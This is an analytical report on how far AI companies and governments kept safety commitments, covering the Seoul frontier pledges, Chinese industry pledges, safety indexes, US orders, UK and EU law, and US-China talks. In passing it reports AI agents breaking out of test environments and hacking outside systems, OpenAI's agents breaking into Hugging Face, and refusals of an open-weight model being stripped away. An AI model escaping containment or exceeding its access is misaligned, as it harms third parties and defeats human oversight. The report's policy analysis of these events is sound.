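AI companies have only partly kept the promises they made in Seoul, and the Chinese signatories have the weakest record. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the promised safety framework, but none of the three Chinese companies had. Several leading American companies published frameworks and then weakened the most demanding part, the promise to hold back a model they cannot make safe.

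### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a safety framework. A framework sets out which risks the company tests for, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it does when a model reaches that level. The companies were to set their risk thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025.

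They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls this a strong commitment because it puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure.

These promises are more specific than anything governments signed at the summits. Anyone can check a company's website for a framework, and publishing one requires little sacrifice. Withholding a finished model could lose a company its market position, but outsiders can't tell whether it has kept that promise until it discloses its thresholds.

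Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one later addition of organisations, on 7 February 2025, so MiniMax and 01.AI joined the official list days before the Paris summit. The low initial number may reflect late outreach rather than a lack of Chinese interest. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the commitments' creators approached Chinese companies only in the lead-up to Seoul, once they realised how much Chinese participation would matter.

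### Who has published a safety framework?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of company frameworks. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed twelve published frameworks and eight signatories without one. Grouped by the companies' home countries, the results were:

| Home country | Published a framework | Had not published one |
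|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. If both counted, six companies would still be in breach, three of them Chinese.

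Three companies are too few to establish a national pattern. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the twenty signatories, all three Chinese companies would have been among them about 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation but a possible one. Mistral also broke the promise, even though it is based in the European Union, a leader in AI safety regulation.

Zhipu and Mistral had still not published frameworks by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) stopped collecting evidence. Zhipu, which had signed on the first day, was sixteen months late by then. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, does not grade MiniMax or 01.AI.

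The Seoul commitments deserve only part of the credit for the existing frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its own the same year, both before the Seoul summit. The commitments are more likely to have influenced Nvidia, which joined after the summit. An earlier version of METR's list includes Nvidia among the companies without a framework. But by the time Nvidia published one, Europe had adopted a code of practice that asks for such documents, so Seoul was not the only pressure on it.

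### Chinese companies' promises at home

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a body guided by China's industry ministry, organised the pledge. The companies promised to assess models for safety before release, keep testing them afterwards (including by attacking them), and fix vulnerabilities promptly.

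Singer compared this pledge with the Seoul commitments and concluded that they had probably inspired it directly, because the promises were similar and sometimes identically worded. If so, this is one of the clearest examples of a summit text having an effect in China. That text was written for companies, and the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit.

However, the organisers left out the most important part of the Seoul commitments, the thresholds and what a company will do when a model reaches them. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to appear supportive of AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese pledge goes further in other areas, with more detailed promises on data and infrastructure security and a specific commitment to safety measures for open-source projects.

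The Chinese pledge is hard to break because it sets no thresholds. Some of it also repeats existing Chinese rules, which required a security assessment before the launch of many public AI services, so a company could keep much of its promise by obeying the law.

On a more hopeful reading, the pledge matters more for what regulators may later require than for what companies do now. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the pledge, and Singer points out that earlier work by the alliance became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

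The organisers revised the pledge in July 2025, at a session of the Shanghai AI conference hosted by CnAISDA, the association that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. Five more companies signed the revised version, which added a promise to assess the risk of people abusing AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this phrase as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

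DeepSeek signed the original pledge but did not join the second round, an absence that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls conspicuous. Staying out of the revision does not amount to withdrawing from the original pledge. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

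### The framework from a laboratory that had not signed

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the Chinese document that comes closest to what the Seoul signatories promised, although the laboratory had not signed. The framework covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and offers other developers a model to copy.

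The framework has two kinds of thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning. When a model approaches one, the developer adds protections and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk and can lead the developer to restrict further work on the model or its public release. One red line for biology is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents, which the framework pairs with specific tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. Developers would estimate a model's likely abilities before training it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

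The two organisations also published results from tests of frontier models. Their work shows that publishing thresholds is possible in China, so neither Chinese law nor a lack of technical knowledge can fully explain why the three signatories have not done so. Commercial companies may have reasons to hold back that a state-backed laboratory does not. Customers and regulators can cite a published red line against a company's future product, and Zhipu has more to lose from that than the Shanghai laboratory does.

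### How companies score on safety

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies more broadly. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent it to seven experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report. The experts graded companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades, counting a top grade as 4.3 points.

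| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Had a framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
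| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores are almost identical. The index gives companies some credit for signing, so Zhipu may have no lead in its conduct. This comparison shows no sign that signing had an effect, though two companies are too few to rule one out.

All three Chinese companies scored well below the four leading American ones, but Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than two Western companies, xAI and Mistral. xAI has published a framework, but the reviewers considered it effectively non-binding because nobody at the company has clear authority to enforce it.

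The index measures companies' disclosures better than their conduct. It relies mainly on public information and can't verify companies' claims, and only five of the nine companies, including Zhipu, answered its survey. Two indicators are not neutral measures of safety, because one rewards companies for answering that survey and the other rewards them for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also cautioned that it scored companies on norms, such as self-governance and information sharing, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

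Such differences can explain a low grade for transparency, but they don't excuse a company for failing to publish a document it promised. The 2026 reviewers criticised Chinese companies' reliance on the state, describing deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI. At the Shanghai conference, several people told Graylin and colleagues that testing is thin because American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for it. That may be true of expensive evaluations, but a company doesn't need chips to write down a threshold.

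China's government has better access to the models than the institute does. CAICT published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In July 2025 it evaluated fifteen coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It put one in its safest category, "controllable risk", and rated three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. The evaluators were concerned, among other things, about how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model.

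CAICT helped create the industry pledge and also tests the companies' models, so it is well placed to check whether they keep their word. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of the reported results are anonymous. Officials may know which company has a dangerous model, but customers and foreign governments do not. The evaluations can therefore help regulators but do little to make the pledge credible abroad.

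The testing is at least moving towards frontier risks. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its safety benchmark, and AI Safety in China describes a considerable increase in attention to those risks. Concordia AI launched a new version of its separate monitoring platform in July 2026, then reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Companies' safeguards therefore have to work better than before, though the rise doesn't prove that companies have become more careless, since more capable models can do more harm.

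The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested Chinese models. It finished assessing Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Zhipu released it as an open-weight model. CAISI found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models, but seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. American officials have an interest in finding fault with a Chinese rival, but these findings are too mixed to be merely partisan. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability about level with that of an OpenAI model from December 2025. Zhipu had therefore released a model within about six months of the American frontier without ever saying what level of danger would have stopped the release.

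### Have Western companies done better?

Western companies have generally published more, but some have retreated from what they published. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. METR's *Published company policies* lists four new versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, and a fifth since.

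The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The promise these companies signed in Seoul contains no such exception. They have published frameworks, as promised, but have made the harder part of the commitment conditional on what their rivals do. Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework, but one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

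Nobody punishes a company for breaking a safety promise, so the promises that last are mostly those that companies can keep without losing much to competitors, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about treaties would predict. Zhang and colleagues conclude from Anthropic's reversal that voluntary promises are too fragile and that Chinese regulators should make safety frameworks compulsory.

Researchers have checked Western companies in more detail against an older set of promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its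 models to find weaknesses. They then searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting their models' parameters from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this.

These scores probably understate how well the companies kept their commitments. A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish any. A company could also reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its models. But without public evidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping a promise or ignoring it. They have much the same difficulty judging the American companies here as they do judging the Chinese companies behind CAICT's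 anonymous results.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once and had no measurement from before it signed. They recommend that companies report what they did differently as a result of signing. They also found that earlier signatories tended to score higher. This looks like a selection effect, since the companies that cared most about safety, or had the largest safety teams, were probably the most willing to sign. The Seoul signatories may differ from other companies for the same reason.

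### Why did Zhipu delay GLM-5.3?

The clearest case of a Chinese company holding back a model is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu announced the model on 14 August 2026 but said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that Zhipu was the first Chinese laboratory he knew of to publicly give safety as a reason for such a delay.

Zhipu was concerned about hacking. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. The model found 84.5% of the known flaws in one test, compared with 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, although the best American models scored over 76%.

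During the delay, Zhipu gave selected security partners access to the model, tested it further and strengthened its safeguards. It published the weights on 28 August. The delay probably had some value, because it gave defenders a short head start. Zhipu claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

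It is much less clear whether the Seoul commitments played any part. Zhipu had already signed them when it released GLM-5.2 in June, and it is not known to have delayed that model over safety, so the commitments can't explain the difference. The model's abilities and the example set by competitors had both changed. Zhipu's announcement promised to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process", which Baptista and Chen thought resembled Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic started in April to give selected organisations access to its restricted Mythos model.

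Zhipu also had commercial reasons to draw attention to the danger, since warning that a model is almost too good at hacking also advertises its skill. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes cybersecurity as a new selling point for the company. But a company interested only in publicity could have made the same claim without a delay, so the two-week delay is some evidence of real concern.

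Pressure from the Chinese government may also explain Zhipu's careful, staged release. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Soon afterwards, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, defended openness in a staff memo, arguing that security comes from broad participation and oversight, not technological barriers (Business Standard, *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*). The approach may have helped the company show regulators that open models can be managed. No public evidence confirms this motive, but it fits the timing at least as well as a promise from 2024 does.

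The delay did not fulfil the Seoul commitments, whatever prompted it. Zhipu never said what test result would have led it to keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considered that option or had decided on release from the start. Zhipu would have been more convincing if it had named a threshold before testing, published the results of its two weeks of work, and explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

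### Why open weights make the promise harder to keep

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, but a company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model on the day of release. UK AISI explains that a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, cut off particular users or withdraw the model. After an open-weight release, the developer permanently loses these options. People can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

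In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people after a problem with the images. In June 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its newest models when the US government ordered it to. Both companies could act after release because they still controlled the models. If the Chinese government ordered Zhipu to withdraw GLM-5.3, Zhipu could take down its own copy and stop offering the model online, but it could not recall the copies that others had already downloaded.

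When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Anthropic later tested the published version and found that its refusals could be weakened while it remained able to do most of its normal work, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so it benefits from the argument that open models' safeguards can be weakened. But the US government's assessment of GLM-5.2 makes the same general point, that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

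An open-weight developer therefore has to judge before release whether a model would still meet its threshold after someone had removed the protections, because it can't recall the weights afterward. A closed developer can judge the model with its protections in place. Much of Zhipu's work during its two-week delay went into protections that a determined user can remove.

Zhipu kept some control through its licence. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the company did not use the MIT licence, one of the most permissive. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, some companies that host the model for others must pass a Zhipu security review if their revenue is above a set level. This may influence large, legitimate businesses, which have reason to honour a contract, but it won't stop a criminal.

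Openness also has safety benefits, so it is unreasonable to treat every open release as a broken promise. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways a closed developer would not allow, and defenders can use it without anyone's permission. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. But the same freedom helps attackers. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

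Some Western companies face the same difficulty. Meta was promoting its open Llama 3 model when it signed the Seoul commitments, and Mistral publishes weights too. But openness is central to how Chinese laboratories have won users abroad, so promising to withhold a dangerous model would be a bigger sacrifice for them than for a company that never planned to publish its weights. Their best models are also now close enough to the frontier for a mistaken release, which cannot be reversed, to matter.

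## Did Western governments act on the declarations they signed?

Western governments followed up on Bletchley mostly by building institutions. Britain and the United States set up public bodies that test frontier models, and the summit plausibly helped bring both about. Neither country has a national law that requires developers to submit models for safety testing. The European Union has a law regulating frontier models, but began writing it well before the summit.

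Western governments' records provide a comparison for China's. If no signatory changed its laws because of a declaration, the fact that China did not either is evidence more about the declarations than about Beijing's sincerity.

### Washington's two executive orders

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the order required developers of AI systems more advanced than any at that time to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

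The Bletchley Declaration can't have directly caused Biden's order, because the order came first. The summit may have affected the timing, since Ritchie and colleagues call it a focal point for governments to set out their positions. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in the same month as the order, perhaps for the same reason, so any credit Bletchley gets for the order should extend to the Chinese initiative. But the White House had already obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies that July, so a similar order would probably have appeared without a summit.

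The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the US signature on the Bletchley declaration didn't prevent this. The declaration left each government to act "as appropriate", so the revocation didn't breach it, and the United States faced no visible consequences.

The Trump administration then refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, and neither decision led to any obvious change in domestic policy. Policy next changed on 2 June 2026, with an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Trump had postponed the order for two weeks over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

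The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on these measures authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

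Biden's order required companies to report to officials on tests they had run. Trump's scheme is voluntary, but it gives officials deeper access, because they can examine the model itself if the company agrees.

The June order doesn't mention any summit. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Trump was "seemingly" reacting to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. That fits the administration's change of mind after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April. The New Delhi Declaration is an unlikely cause because it left out such cybersecurity risks.

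On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Trump called this "self-policing". The administration has since added dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord creates no legal duty, but outsiders will soon be able to ask whether the companies have hired their auditors.

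Trump has been blunter about rules from abroad. At the United Nations in September, he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. Accounts differ on what he opposed in his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* has "globalist" instead of "robust". The Daily Sabah wording would leave room for strict American rules, though the June order suggests he doesn't want those either.

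He does not object to declarations as such. Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed one on supply chains and sensitive technologies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*.

The American record also includes state law. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, though the state signed none of the summit texts.

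### Where did the safety institutes come from?

Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), is the clearest example of a body that came out of the summit, but it already existed under another name before the declaration. In spring 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, partly to make Britain more competitive. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit, and his government refocused the taskforce on safety and appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. The taskforce became the institute in November.

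The summit and the institute therefore both came from Sunak's decision to seek a leading role in AI safety. Without the declaration, Britain would still have had the money, the staff and the mission. The summit probably did more to turn the taskforce into a standing institution that other governments could copy.

Several did. The United States announced its own AI safety institute at Bletchley, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the Biden administration set up its model testing to mirror the institutes in Britain and the EU. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed that November. The best evidence that the summits changed what governments did is that all these governments chose the same kind of body, and mostly the same name, within about a year.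 The success of ChatGPT can explain why they were all worried about AI, but not why they responded in such similar ways.

The institutes depend on companies' goodwill. In May 2024 a committee of British MPs found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes this as a breach of the agreement at Bletchley. The committee said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov that the summit "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models". The published text on testing was vaguer, so companies that withheld their models may not have broken any written promise.

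Access has improved since then. By October 2026 AISI had again received major US models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the American institute has new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing before release.

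Both institutes have also survived political hostility or indifference, with some changes of purpose. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, according to the technology secretary's letter to MPs (Kyle, 2025). The Trump administration kept the American institute after revoking Biden's order, but relaunched it as CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department complained at the time that others had used regulation "under the guise of national security" (quoted in ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*).

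The American body now has a third name, because Trump has told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes testing models for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Although the body was announced at a summit on international cooperation, its remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which can mean resisting some of the results of that cooperation.

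Britain's institute, set up around the time of the first summit, has persuaded the prime minister to seek another international agreement, but not yet to pass a law. It wrote to Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". Burnham read from the letter to MPs on 30 November and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He wants independent experts to assess how companies manage risks, and developers to report incidents (International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

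### Britain's missing law

Sunak said before Bletchley that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the declaration by demanding binding requirements on companies. His party, Labour, won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

The planned bill would have been the most direct way to turn summit pledges into law. It was meant to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and give the government's AI safety institute more independence from ministers, according to media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute. The government never introduced it. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. None of the 37 planned bills the King set out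 in May 2026 was for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

Ministers have since given several reasons for waiting. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in autumn 2026 that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed work mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Copyright law also does not apply to models that companies train elsewhere and sell in Britain.

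In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government did propose a clause in a cybersecurity bill that month. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that members of the House of Lords also want to use the bill to give AISI statutory powers.

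The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered none of this enough. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found in November that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs want a bill in the next session and a regulator separate from AISI that could pause risky training and block a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

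The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's best counterargument in early December. He argued in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that frontier development happens in the United States and, after a lag, in China, so forcing companies to accept tests might only make Britain lose access to their models. This is a real constraint on a medium-sized market, but it was just as real when his party promised the law in 2024.

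In Britain, the Bletchley Declaration mainly gave critics something to quote. The recent pressure for a law owes more to incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked outside systems. If Parliament legislates in 2027, those incidents will be a better explanation than the 2023 declaration.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in legislating on AI, but the declarations influenced its law the least. The European Commission outlined its plans in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In June 2023, five months before Bletchley, the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

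One part of the EU's AI Act is recent enough for the summit to have influenced it. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But Ritchie and colleagues trace the idea to an industry trend in which a few models that used enormous amounts of computing seemed likely to dominate the market. The EU would almost certainly have passed the Act without the summit, and would probably have included this category.

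The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also run safety evaluations, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

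By the tests of specificity, cost and checking, this is the most substantive policy of any signatory. It fails only the test of cause.

### A fair comparison with China

| | Public testing of frontier models | Binding duties aimed at frontier risks | Likely contribution of the summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, with companies' consent | Reporting duty from 2023 to 2025, no general federal duty since | Helped create the institute |
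| Britain | Yes, with companies' consent | None, despite the 2024 promise | Helped make the taskforce an institute |
| European Union | Yes, with legal powers | Yes | Little |
| China | Some, by state-backed bodies | None yet; a standard on AI agents is being drafted | Helped create CnAISDA |

On law, China's record looks much like those of Britain and the United States. None of the three followed its signature with a frontier AI law, so if that makes China's signature empty, the British and American signatures are empty too. China intervenes more than either country before a chatbot launches, though mainly over content.

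Western governments did more than China to build institutions. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart test leading closed models before release, whereas CnAISDA mostly represents China abroad. However, each government should be judged by what it signed, and Britain never invited China to sign the Bletchley text on testing.

Open government also makes the Western record easier to see, including its failures. Anyone can compare Labour's manifesto with its list of bills. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) criticised AISI in a published letter for leaving a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. Chinese incident reports and test results are mostly confidential or anonymous, so the lack of public evidence of Chinese testing is only weak evidence that little takes place. Comparing the laws is more reliable, because a government has to tell companies about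 a rule it expects them to follow.

The US government is becoming less open too. The White House completed its framework for evaluating models in August 2026 but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. CAISI has since published its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so the pause evidently didn't stop all reports on Chinese models. The cyber benchmarks are also classified, and US tests of domestic models may soon be about as hard for outsiders to check as China's.

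## What have direct talks between Washington and Beijing produced?

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing have produced two agreements, one to discuss AI regularly and one to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. As of 5 December 2026, neither government had announced that the channel was working, and no public report showed that the session they had planned for November had taken place.

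Officials are known to have held two formal sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in the United States in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Most of what outsiders know comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. When a promise appears in both readouts, both governments have publicly accepted it, but a government that leaves it out can later deny having made it.

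### Geneva and the two-year gap

In Geneva, American technical experts met Chinese diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, according to McGuire. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise writes that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry, the economic planning agency, the industry ministry and the CAC as supporting participants on the Chinese side of the earlier talks. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing treated the talks much like past climate talks, as both a technical discussion and a way to steady the whole relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department, which led the American side, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. This is an analyst's interpretation, not an official Chinese account, but if it is right, Chinese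 officials who raised export controls were not necessarily avoiding the subject, since complaints about what was damaging the relationship would fit the purpose of the meeting.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also blames the make-up of the delegations and recommends that each side send both senior officials and technical experts.

The Geneva meeting may still have helped produce the two countries' statement later in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits it with doing so. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years. AI Safety in China reports that Xi told Trump in late 2025 that the countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, but the next formal session was still almost a year away.

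### An agreement in May, a meeting in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. It gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was much more specific. He ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the visit, alongside those on trade and investment, and described them as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state groups. He thought the talks could begin in four to eight weeks, but AI Safety in China notes that China did not confirm this timetable.

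Both governments therefore agreed to a dialogue, but only the American government publicly stated its purpose. China may have wanted a wider agenda. Before the visit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had proposed that the two countries hold a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off".

Beijing also had a new reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on practices for handling misuse and escalating cyberattacks, and for communicating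 in a crisis. This motive doesn't depend on goodwill, though it is narrower than fear of losing control of AI.

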